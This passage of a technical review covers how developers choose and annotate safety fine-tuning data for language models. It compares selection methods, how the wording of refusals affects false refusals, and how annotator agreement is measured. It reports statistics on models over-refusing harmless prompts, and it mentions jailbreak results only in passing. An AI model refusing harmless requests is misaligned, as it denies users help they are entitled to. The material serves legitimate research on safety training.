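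The comparison with the Llama Guard selection is also weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier labels examples without ranking them, so 5,616 is just the number left after filtering. Nobody tested whether 700 of those would have done as well, and the comparison includes no random set of 700. A random 700 might have come close, since 500 unselected examples had brought LLaMA 7B down to about 5 per cent harmful responses in the earlier rerun by Lu and colleagues.

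*DataRx* applies a similar idea to the safety examples that developers mix into fine-tuning for an ordinary task. The method compares the response in the safety set with the one the model itself gives to the same prompt. Each prompt and response together produce a hidden state $h$ (a list of numbers inside the model) at every layer. The method scores the pair by how much closer that state lies to the average of 100 refusals, $C_r$, than to the average of 100 harmful answers, $C_c$:

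$$R = \text{average over layers of } \big[\cos(h, C_r) - \cos(h, C_c)\big]$$

$$\text{SAS} = R_{\text{set}} - R_{\text{own}}$$

The cosine measures how similar two lists of numbers are in direction. The safety adaptation score (SAS) is high when the safety set's response is a firm refusal and the model's own is not. For a prompt asking how to deface Mount Rushmore, the set's refusal scored 0.140 and the model's rambling answer scored −0.100, so the example had an SAS of 0.240 and ranked near the top. For a prompt asking how to slip an insect into someone's food, the model refused, but the set's response began a friendly explanation of how to do it. That example had an SAS of −0.271 and ranked near the bottom. Ranking by SAS can therefore exclude bad responses that nobody has identified.

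In a separate test, the choice of prompts mattered even when the response stayed the same. The researchers sorted harmful prompts from Aegis, one of the publicly available safety datasets, into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. On all three models tested, fine-tuning with the prompts that the model had answered unsafely led to fewer successful attacks than fine-tuning with those it had refused.

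Both methods need access to the model's internals, and a developer has to repeat the ranking for every new model. They also rank by refusal alone, so a careful partial answer to a delicate question would rank low.

### Choosing for coverage

The rankings so far score each example by itself, so a hundred near-copies of one useful prompt could all rank at the top. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) chose each prompt for what it adds to those already chosen. Its dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful prompts and half borderline ones.

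The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a very large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable topics. To find those related to safety, Li and colleagues counted how often each feature was active on a set of safety prompts ($p_{\text{safe}}$) and on ordinary Alpaca instructions ($p_{\text{gen}}$):

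$$\text{Score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{1-p_{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{gen}}}{1-p_{\text{gen}}}$$

A small constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. A feature for biological weapons scored 15.19 and one for punctuation scored −7.27. Every feature that scores above zero counts as a safety feature, including some irrelevant ones such as academic job titles, which often appear in harmful prompts that ask the model to play a professor.

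The selection rule then picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}$$

$\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety features in prompt $x$ that no chosen prompt has yet covered, and $|x|$ is the prompt's length in words. The rule is greedy, so it takes the best prompt at each step and never revises an earlier choice. If two prompts tie, it takes the one whose new features have the higher total score.

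Here is how it works on four invented prompts:

| Prompt | Words | Safety features | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Help me fake invoices to hide stolen funds" | 8 | forgery, fraud, theft, money laundering | 4/8 = **0.50** | chosen | chosen |
| B. "Write a fake invoice for me" | 6 | forgery, fraud | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| C. "How do I secretly track my ex's phone?" | 8 | stalking, surveillance | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/8 = **0.25** | chosen |
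| D. A role-play about a crime boss | 40 | forgery, fraud, stalking, surveillance, gun-running, poisoning | 6/40 = 0.15 | 4/40 = 0.10 | 2/40 = **0.05** |

A wins the first round. B, which had been second, then drops to zero because A already covers forgery and fraud. C wins the second round, and D wins the third because it still adds gun-running and poisoning.

With a budget of two prompts, the rule selects A and C, which together cover six features. Without dividing by length, it would select D and then A, which cover eight. Li and colleagues accept the lower coverage because long prompts activate more features simply by being long, and a set full of long role-plays would prepare a model badly for short, blunt requests.

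The researchers tested the per-word rule by choosing 1,200 prompts in five ways from TRIDENT-Core, a machine-written safety set of 26,000 examples. They fine-tuned the same Llama 3.1 8B model, which had already been trained on Alpaca, on each selection. Averaged over six sets of harmful prompts, the model gave unsafe responses to 8.9 per cent of prompts with the per-word rule, 10.9 per cent with the rule that ignores length, 12.2 per cent when the researchers grouped prompts by meaning and sampled from the groups, and 13.1 per cent with random selection. The rule that ignores length did much worse on short requests, with 5.8 per cent unsafe responses on one such test against 0.6 per cent for the per-word rule.

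Two results weaken the case for coverage. A model trained on a set chosen to cover as few safety features as possible gave unsafe responses 13.2 per cent of the time, about the same as one trained on a random set (13.1 per cent). When the researchers later trained on 2,400 random prompts from the same source, unsafe responses fell to 3.1 per cent. If the two experiments used the same training settings, doubling the number of random prompts improved safety more than choosing 1,200 carefully.

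A developer can also aim for coverage while generating the data. *Data Advisor* (2024) uses a language model to keep a running summary of the harms in a growing dataset, name one that is missing, and request a prompt about it. If the summary lists self-harm, violence and illegal activities, for example, the model may name cyberbullying, and the next prompt might ask about spreading rumours online. Three models were trained on 10,000 such prompts, with responses from a safety-trained model. On a safety test with eleven categories of harm, they scored on average 10.1 points higher than models trained on 10,000 prompts generated without this method. The method also produced more varied prompts, in which 91.8 per cent of eight-word sequences were distinct, compared with at most 42 per cent without it.

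### Comparing LIS with sets of its own size

Li and colleagues compared LIS with TRIDENT-Core, TRIDENT-Edge (a sister set of 19,000 examples) and WildJailbreak, using both the full sets and random samples of 2,400. This does more than most such comparisons to separate the effect of which examples are used from the effect of how many there are.

They summarise each model with an F1 score, a common way to combine two rates into one. F1 is the harmonic mean of two numbers:

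$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In this study, $R$ (recall) is 100 minus the average percentage of unsafe responses to harmful prompts, and $P$ (precision) is 100 minus the average percentage of refusals to harmless prompts. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. A model that refuses everything has $R = 100$ and $P = 0$, so its F1 is 0. For LIS, $R$ is 95.62 and $P$ is 72.27, which gives 82.3. (Textbook precision is the share of refusals that were justified, and depends on how many harmful prompts the test contains. The $P$ in this study does not.)

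These are the results for the Llama model:

| Training set | Examples | Unsafe responses | False refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 64.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 67.8 |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 71.5 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 |
| TRIDENT-Core, full | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 65.5 |
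| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 |

LIS has the highest F1 because the model trained on it refuses far fewer harmless prompts. The models trained on the full TRIDENT sets were safer, most clearly on jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's safety training. On one jailbreak test, the LIS model gave unsafe responses to 12.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 7.3 per cent for full TRIDENT-Edge and 8.3 per cent for full TRIDENT-Core. The gap was wider on a second model, Qwen3.5 9B, where the rates were 26.2 per cent for LIS and 8.8 per cent for full TRIDENT-Edge. F1 treats unsafe responses and refusals of harmless prompts as equally serious, so a developer worried about jailbreaks might reasonably prefer the TRIDENT models.

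More data helped in one case. Going from 2,400 to 262,000 WildJailbreak examples reduced both kinds of error on the Llama model and raised F1 on both models. WildJailbreak includes borderline prompts as well as harmful ones, so the larger set added more of both. The TRIDENT sets contain only harmful prompts, and adding more of them barely changed the results.

On the Llama model, LIS has a higher F1 score than full WildJailbreak only because of one test, FalseReject. The false-refusal figure averages five sets of harmless prompts, and the LIS model did worse than the WildJailbreak model on three of them. On *XSTest*, which has handwritten prompts, the LIS model refused 34.8 per cent and the WildJailbreak model 6.4 per cent. On FalseReject, the LIS model refused 10.5 per cent and the WildJailbreak model 48.7 per cent. Li and colleagues say that FalseReject inspired the process that generated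 the LIS borderline prompts, so the test may resemble the training data. Without FalseReject, the F1 scores on the Llama model would be 79.5 for LIS and 82.4 for full WildJailbreak. On the Qwen model, LIS would still be ahead, by 86.1 to 83.8.

### The mixture matters more than the selection

The random samples from TRIDENT match LIS in size but not in composition, because they contain no borderline prompts. A second experiment shows how much this matters. Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,400 examples of one kind only:

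| Training set (2,400 examples) | Unsafe responses | False refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only, chosen by the greedy rule | 2.1% | 56.5% | 60.3 |
| Borderline prompts only | 27.4% | 18.1% | 77.0 |
| Half of each (LIS) | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |

The harmful prompts that the greedy rule selected scored 60.3 alone, below the 64.3 of a random sample from TRIDENT-Edge. Replacing half of them with borderline prompts halved false refusals and raised unsafe responses by only about two points. Most of the advantage of LIS over TRIDENT therefore comes from the borderline half. The comparison lacks a control that combines 1,200 randomly chosen harmful prompts with the same 1,200 borderline ones.

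Selection may still matter for the borderline half. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure using safety features that a language model had identified from written descriptions, instead of the ones they had found by counting. The Llama model gave unsafe responses about as often as before, but its false refusals rose to 39.1 per cent, which lowered F1 to 74.4. On Qwen, F1 fell only from 87.1 to 85.9.

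The borderline prompts took more steps to produce than the harmful ones. One model rewrote a seed prompt to make it sound riskier until a safety classifier flagged it. Another model then judged whether the flagged prompt was truly harmful, and harmful prompts went back for revision. A final model wrote a response that answered the harmless part and handled the risky part with care. A professional annotator checked 200 of the prompts and passed 91 per cent. The rest were either plainly harmful or too innocent to serve as borderline examples.

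Meta's work on Llama 3, which was much larger in scale but reported in much less detail, supports using borderline examples. Meta found SFT highly effective when it balanced adversarial and borderline examples, with a higher ratio of borderline ones in more difficult risk areas. This makes sense if harmful and harmless requests look most alike in those areas, because a model trained only on the harmful ones can't learn the difference.

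The right balance also depends on the size of the model, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter one. Meta attributes the larger model's better trade-off to its ability to tell adversarial prompts from borderline ones. It also used different mixtures for different model sizes in DPO. For other languages, it added adversarial and borderline examples in rounds and monitored both error rates. Meta published none of the ratios, so other developers can copy only the procedure.

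Ordinary instructions matter as well as safety examples. *Data Advisor* used about 10,000 safety examples and 9,000 ordinary instructions. When the researchers trained a Mistral model on the safety examples alone, more than 99 per cent of its responses to harmful questions were safe, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 16.9 per cent, to below that of the base model. When they trained it on the ordinary instructions alone, safety dropped by 51.5 per cent on one test and 23.0 per cent on the other. The model trained on the mixture also scored higher on MMLU than the one trained on ordinary instructions alone, so adding safety examples did not reduce the model's general knowledge. However, MMLU contains no borderline prompts, so these results don't show how often the model refused harmless requests.

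*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) controls the number of safety examples and their influence on training with separate settings. The setting $p$ fixes the proportion of candidate examples to keep, and $\rho$ fixes how strongly the resulting safety set influences training. Because the method averages the loss over each dataset, a larger safety set does not automatically have more influence.

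### How the refusals begin

A developer can choose the right prompts in the right proportions and still train too much caution into the model through the responses. *Refuse without Refusal* took 256 harmful prompts and varied only the way the responses declined. The researchers combined each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with requests from a set of malicious instructions and how often they answered the safe prompts in *XSTest*:

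| Form of the response | Malicious requests complied with | Safe *XSTest* prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Refusal statement in the middle | 3% | 58% |
| Refusal statement at the end | 4% | 60% |
| Refusal statement alone | 2% | 48% |
| Reasons alone | 6% | 71% |
| Reasons alone, naming the request | 5% | 80% |
| Reasons alone, in general terms | 2% | 66% |

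The first row describes the usual refusal, an apology followed by an explanation, which led to the most false refusals. Moving the apology to the end of the response raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39 to 60 per cent. Removing it helped even more, and a response without it still declines. For a request about counterfeit money, such a response explains that counterfeiting is illegal and describes the consequences. Explanations that named counterfeiting worked better than ones that referred to "this kind of behavior".

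The improvement had a small drawback, as models trained on reasons alone complied with slightly more malicious requests. A Mistral model trained on reasons that named the request complied with 8 per cent, compared with none for one trained on the usual form. On four jailbreak tests, models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on the usual form.

The next test suggested that repetition was the cause, rather than the apology itself, as the researchers had expected. When they put the phrase "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the model answered only 44 per cent of the safe *XSTest* prompts, nearly as few as with the apology, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Replacing the fixed apology with 15 different wordings raised the share from 39 to 55 per cent. A fixed opening seems to teach the model to react to surface features that happen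 to accompany it in training.

In another test, the researchers added a refusal statement only to the responses whose prompts contained one particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "steal", the model answered 52 per cent of harmless prompts containing it, down from 64 per cent. When the word was "shoot", the share fell from 88 to 72 per cent. Meta's question about stealing the spotlight from a friend is the kind of prompt that such a model would wrongly refuse. The result for "money" is less clear, because the model answered far fewer harmless money questions whichever word the researchers chose.

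Meta required all new safety data for Llama 3 to follow its guideline on refusal tone, and revised older examples using both model rewriting and human editing. Meta reports that this significantly improved the model's wording, but gives no figures and does not mention any effect on false refusals. If such a guideline leads annotators to open every refusal with the same sentence, the data could look more consistent while the model becomes more likely to refuse harmless requests. A developer can avoid this by specifying the tone but not the wording.

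### When adding safety data makes a model less safe

The results from *DataRx* show how much harm a badly chosen handful of examples can do. The researchers fine-tuned three models that were already safety-trained on seven ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics, medical questions and translation. They mixed in one safety example for every hundred task examples, which comes to between about 70 and 100 examples per task. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response:

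| Safety examples added (1%) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, highest SAS | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, longest responses | 53.7 | 57.3 | 83.1 |
| Aegis, highest SAS | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

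Random examples from BeaverTails, a public set of 334,000 question-and-answer pairs, nearly tripled the rate of unsafe responses from Llama 3, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. The exact figures for the chosen examples are uncertain, because one table gives 13.7 per cent for Llama 3 with BeaverTails and another gives 17.2, but this discrepancy is far smaller than the difference between the two sources.

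The researchers attribute the harm to noisy, low-quality examples, and some of their evidence supports this. When they used only BeaverTails examples that paired a harmful prompt with a refusal, the rate for Llama 3 fell from 59.2 to 27.9 per cent, so responses that did not refuse, such as the friendly reply about insects, probably caused much of the harm.

However, the researchers did not measure how many labels were wrong, and a harmful response in BeaverTails is not necessarily a label error. Annotators marked each answer in the set as safe or unsafe. An unsafe answer labeled "unsafe" is correct data for training a classifier, and becomes harmful only when a developer trains a model to imitate it. If the random sample included such answers, the mistake was in how the researchers used the set, and better annotation would not have prevented it.

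Wrong responses don't explain all of the harm. Even with only refusals, BeaverTails left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less safe than they were with no safety examples. BeaverTails and Aegis differ in their prompts, wording and response length as well as their labels. When the researchers used another model to rewrite the BeaverTails examples in the style of each task, the rate for Llama 3 returned to 20.5 per cent, about where it was with no safety examples. Aegis did very well when the researchers chose its examples at random, but did great harm when they chose its longest responses.

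The experiment shows that a developer should inspect a public safety set before mixing any of it into training, because a hundred examples can undo earlier safety work. It does not measure how much correcting labels would help. To measure that, the researchers would have to replace only the BeaverTails responses that break the policy, then train again with the same prompts, number of examples and proportion.

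## Writing a safety policy that annotators can apply consistently

A developer can replace responses that break its policy only if people agree on which ones do. Meta had the most trouble with vendor annotations where the policy was nuanced. Annotators can label responses inconsistently under such a policy even when they all read it carefully.

### Intent, context and degree

Annotators can easily apply a ban on bomb-making instructions, but they have more trouble when a label depends on what the user intends, where the words appear, or how much detail is too much. The policy for the Aegis dataset, published in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), relies on such judgements throughout. It allows a response to explain how criminals commit crimes if the explanation is not detailed enough to serve as a roadmap for new ones. It treats helping with a weapons crime as a violation, "especially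 when the person indicates that they may act on the information". *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, gives the example "I will kill you", which counts as violence under OpenAI's categories but may be unobjectionable in a story.

None of these rules defines exactly where safe text becomes unsafe, so each annotator has to decide. Ghosh and colleagues asked their annotators to consider the speaker's intent, the tone, and whether the text made them uncomfortable. Two people can follow that instruction and still disagree, because different things make them uncomfortable.

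The Aegis annotators could also label unclear cases "Needs Caution", and these make up about 13 per cent of the dataset. Whoever trains a model on the data has to decide how to treat them. Ghosh and colleagues trained one classifier that treated these examples as unsafe and another that treated them as safe. The first had a higher F1 score on the Aegis test (0.85 against 0.76) but a lower one on OpenAI's moderation test (0.68 against 0.77), which follows a different policy. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) used a later version of Aegis and counted every tied vote as unsafe. Annotators never see these choices, which affect what a model learns as much as a written rule would.

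Gaps in the instructions can also produce poor labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators ranking responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues note that fixing such problems often means relabelling the data or collecting it again.

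### A question about paracetamol

The Aegis rule on self-harm forbids information about methods of suicide or self-harm but allows general information, such as statistics. If users express or imply a wish to harm themselves, the response may offer only health resources.

Suppose a user asks, "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" The model states the maximum daily dose printed on the packet, warns that many cold remedies contain the same drug, and advises anyone who has taken more than the maximum to get medical help at once. Two annotators, Ana and Ben, have to label the response.

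Ana marks the response as allowed. She counts it as general information because the user has shown no sign of distress, people with a bad cold have good reason to ask, and the dose is on the packet. Ben marks it as a violation. He counts the point at which paracetamol becomes dangerous as information about a method, because people do use it to harm themselves. He also thinks that asking may imply a wish to self-harm. Both readings fit the rule, because it does not define "method", "general information" or "imply" closely enough to settle the case.

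A developer could replace the rule with questions that annotators answer in order:

1. Does the user state or hint, anywhere in the conversation, at a wish to hurt themselves? A question about a dangerous dose is not a hint by itself. If the answer is yes, the response must give no amounts and must direct the user to crisis or emergency help. Any other response is a violation.
2. If the answer is no, does the response give an amount as deadly, or explain how to make an overdose worse or harder to treat? If it does, it is a violation.
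3. If it does neither, it is allowed. It may give the dose on the packet, describe symptoms and urge the user to get help. A response that withholds the packet dose is a false refusal, and annotators should mark it as one.

Ana and Ben now both answer "no" twice and mark the response as allowed. If the user had first written "I can't face another day", both would mark the same response as a violation, because it gives an amount but no crisis contact.

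The new rule works because the developer made the decision that Ana and Ben were each making alone. That decision has drawbacks. A novelist who asks for a deadly dose will not get one, and some people will think the packet dose too risky to give to a stranger. The annotators would apply a worse rule just as consistently, so their agreement does not show that the developer chose well. The rule also leaves some cases unclear. If a user says that her grandmother is "ready to go" and then asks the same question, annotators will disagree about whether that is a hint, and the developer will have to add the case to the guideline as an example.

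The numbered questions cover the request and the response separately, as do Mu and colleagues, who use two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or an answer. The categories include borderline requests that are permitted, such as asking the model to classify a harmful text. Once annotators have found the right category, they don't have to decide how cautious the response should be.

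Mu and colleagues also show how to turn a question of degree into a count. In a simplified version of their rule for ranking refusals, a short apology with a statement of inability gets 7 points, loses a point for each undesirable quality (such as judgemental language), and drops to 1 if it contains any forbidden content. Annotators can apply this rule more consistently than "rate how good this refusal is". However, it rewards the apologetic opening that led to more false refusals in *Refuse without Refusal*.

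### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

The developer could instead have kept both labels, on the grounds that Ana and Ben hold different and reasonable views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which people apply one belief that the developer has written down, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own judgement and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. They don't consider either approach better in general, but they argue that a developer has to choose one. If the guidelines leave the choice open, the dataset neither records people's opinions clearly nor applies any policy.

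In one experiment, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators who gave their personal opinion agreed 73.9 per cent of the time on average, while those who applied detailed guidelines agreed 93.7 per cent of the time. The third group, which received only a short definition of hate speech, agreed 72.5 per cent of the time. It also disagreed about much the same posts as the group that gave opinions, which suggests that people with a brief definition fall back on their own views. The experiment covered one kind of harm and measured only consistency, but it suggests that a developer whose policy consists of one-sentence definitions is likely to get inconsistent labels.

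Written guidelines also expose the developer's opinions to criticism. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) published the annotator instructions for *BeaverTails*, and the examples under violence and crime include "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations". Many readers would object to that, and they can do so because the opinion is written down rather than spread invisibly across thousands of labels, as it would be in a descriptive dataset.

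The best-known case for keeping disagreement is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). US raters of different ages and ethnic groups each judged the safety of a chatbot's last response in all 350 conversations. After 19 raters were removed for poor work, every conversation had 104 ratings, while most datasets have three to five. The questions invited raters to give their impressions. For example, a question from a companion set of 990 conversations, reprinted in *SimBench* (2025), asks whether raters "perceive" the response to be unsafe for any reason.

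The raters' majority vote differed from a safety expert's label in 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent, only the expert saw a violation, and in 4 per cent, only the majority did. Aroyo and colleagues argue that a single correct label hides real differences between people, and that developers should study the whole spread of ratings.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found such differences between groups in the same data. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Labeling by majority vote discards one of these views.

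Some of the variation in ratings comes from mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from errors and badly designed questions. Only the expert flagged 30 per cent of the conversations, which could mean that the public is more tolerant than the expert or that the raters missed something.

For most safety fine-tuning, a developer needs prescriptive labels, because supervised fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. If 60 annotators out of 100 would answer the question about paracetamol and 40 would refuse, training on all their responses would push the model towards refusing about 40 per cent of the time. Few people, including the annotators, would choose that policy.

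Descriptive ratings are more useful before the policy exists, because they show where people differ and whose objections a rule would override. They also suit a classifier that predicts how many people will object to a response, since it can train on the spread of opinion. They can also work for preference pairs when the developer has no rule about something, such as tone, and wants to know what users like.

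### Measuring agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben each label 1,000 prompts as "violates" or "allowed":

| | Ben: violates | Ben: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: violates | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Ana: allowed | 60 | 780 | 840 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

They agree on 880 prompts, or 88 per cent. But most prompts are harmless, so two people who chose labels at random in these proportions would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

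$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

- $p_o$ is the observed agreement, here 0.88.
- $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

Ana and Ben each say "violates" 16 per cent of the time and "allowed" 84 per cent of the time. By chance, they would both say "violates" on 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256 of the prompts and both say "allowed" on 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.7056. So $p_e$ is 0.7312, and

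$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.7312}{1 - 0.7312} = \frac{0.1488}{0.2688} \approx 0.55$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ana and Ben achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Their agreement on harmless prompts hides how poorly they agree on violations. Of the 220 prompts that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 100.

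Raw agreement overstates annotators' consistency more as violations become rarer. If Ben flags 20 prompts in 1,000 and Ana marks everything as allowed without reading it, they agree on 98 per cent, but kappa is 0. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04 per cent of the user prompts they sampled, so they stopped relying on raw agreement. Instead, for each category, their auditors checked ten examples that annotators had flagged and ten that a model had scored as likely violations, and calculated an F1 score from the results.

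Röttger and colleagues measured agreement in their hate speech experiment with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators. It was 0.20 for the group that gave opinions, 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the group with the short definition. The group that gave opinions had raw agreement of 74 per cent, but agreed little beyond chance.

Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on how common violations are. If Ana and Ben had agreed on 440 violations and 440 allowed prompts and disagreed on the other 120, with each flagging half, raw agreement would again be 88 per cent, but kappa would be 0.76. A developer should therefore report kappa together with raw agreement and the share of items that each annotator flagged.

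Krippendorff's alpha also works for more than two annotators. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels, which helps when each annotator sees only part of a dataset. On a rating scale, it can count the difference between 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than that between 1 and 2.

### What agreement safety datasets achieve

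Published figures cover very different tasks. For *WildGuard* (2024), three annotators judged 1,725 prompts and responses for harm and refusal. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), annotators sorted 200 responses into refusing and complying, and counted any usable harmful help as complying, even if a warning came first. *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis* (2023) is about labelling single sentences as sexual or not. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful responses were on a five-point scale. The seven raters in *Farsight* (2024) had the more speculative task of judging how severe and how likely the potential harms of AI applications were.

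| What annotators judged | Source | Corrected for chance | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a response refuses or complies | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | 0.89 | 95.0% |
| Whether a response refuses | *WildGuard* | 0.72 | – |
| How harmful a response is | *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | 0.80 (alpha) | – |
| Whether a sentence is sexual | *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis* | 0.79 | 87% |
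| Whether a post is hateful, with detailed guidelines | Röttger and colleagues | 0.78 | 93.7% |
| Whether a post is hateful, by personal opinion | Röttger and colleagues | 0.20 | 73.9% |
| Whether a question and answer are safe | Ji and colleagues | about 0.63 (estimate) | 81.7% |
| Whether a prompt is harmful | *WildGuard* | 0.55 | – |
| Whether a response is harmful | *WildGuard* | 0.50 | – |
| Which types of harm a conversation contains | Ghosh and colleagues | – | about 74% |
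| Which response is less harmful | Ji and colleagues | about 0.22 (estimate) | 60.9% |
| How likely a potential harm is | *Farsight* | 0.14 | – |
| How severe a potential harm is | *Farsight* | 0.09 | – |

The two estimates for BeaverTails are simple calculations from the published percentages. Annotators marked about 55 per cent of its question-and-answer pairs as unsafe, so they would agree on about 51 per cent by chance. For the ranking, the estimate assumes chance agreement of 50 per cent.

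Few datasets publish agreement for each type of harm, so a comparison must rely on studies of a single type. With a clear question, annotators agreed about equally well on sexual content (0.79) and hate speech (0.78). For harm in general, agreement was lower in *WildGuard* (0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses) but just as high in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (0.80). Röttger and colleagues raised agreement on hate speech from 0.20 to 0.78 just by changing the instructions, a much larger difference than any between types of harm. This suggests that asking a precise question matters more than the type of harm, although the studies also differ in their annotators and in how common violations were.

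The figures are also discouraging for preference data. DPO depends on annotators who can tell which of two responses is better, and the BeaverTails annotators did little better than chance on harmlessness, even though the rule that a safe response always ranks above an unsafe one should have settled many of the pairs.

Annotators can also agree on severe harm but be confused about false refusals. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, annotators most often disagreed about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply that engages with the request. A developer who wants to reduce false refusals needs annotators to make this distinction.

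An overall figure can hide large differences between categories. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automatic safety classifiers flagged similar shares of responses (14, 17 and 20 per cent) but agreed with one another only moderately, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. One reason is that each was more sensitive to certain harms, such as hate speech and sexual harassment for WildGuard's classifier. Human annotators could easily differ in the same way, so a developer should calculate agreement for each category.

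A developer can also improve its agreement figures by discarding difficult items. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test, uses five AI models to check each item against an explicit rule and keeps the item only if at least four agree on the label. Human annotators agreed with the resulting labels 81.6 per cent of the time. This filtering is sensible for a test, but it would remove many borderline examples from a training set.

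DICES treats low agreement among raters as part of its findings rather than as a defect. When Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within ethnic groups, the group that agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, and white raters by two measures of how concentrated the answers were.

### The pilot round

A developer can find most of a policy's gaps before paying for thousands of annotations. In a pilot round, several annotators label the same sample, and the developer uses their disagreements to revise the policy:

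1. Draw a sample with plenty of borderline prompts from every category. Have at least two annotators label it separately, along with someone who helped write the policy. With 50 prompts and agreement like Ana and Ben's, the standard error of kappa is about 0.17, which is too large to tell a poor policy from a good one. With 200 it is about 0.09.
2. Calculate agreement for each category and collect every item on which the labels differ.
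3. Sort these disagreements. If the rule clearly settles the case and an annotator misapplied it, that is a mistake, and the annotator needs training. If no rule covers the case, or careful readers can take the rule in two ways, that is a gap in the policy. The developer should rewrite the rule and add the case as an example.
4. Repeat with new prompts, because annotators will remember the old ones. Stop when agreement no longer improves and the remaining disagreements are mostly mistakes.

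Policy gaps are easier to tell apart from annotator mistakes if annotators record the rule behind each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Ana would have cited the permission to give general information, and Ben would have cited the ban on methods. Both rules are defensible for the same response, which suggests a gap in the policy. If Ben had cited a rule about weapons, that would have been a mistake.

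Oesterling and colleagues tried to sort disagreements by cause using only the labels. For each DICES annotator, they trained a small model made of readable rules and compared it with one trained on the experts' labels. Some annotators had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Clearer instructions could prevent this mistake. Others had objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a gap in the policy, which did not specify whether such responses were adequate.

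They add a third cause, that annotators understand the rule but hold different values. More training or clearer wording will not remove that kind of disagreement, so the developer has to decide whose view the policy will follow. The method gives useful clues about what an annotator was thinking, but not proof. When Oesterling and colleagues tested it on AI annotators, the small models reproduced between 71 and 83 per cent of the labels.

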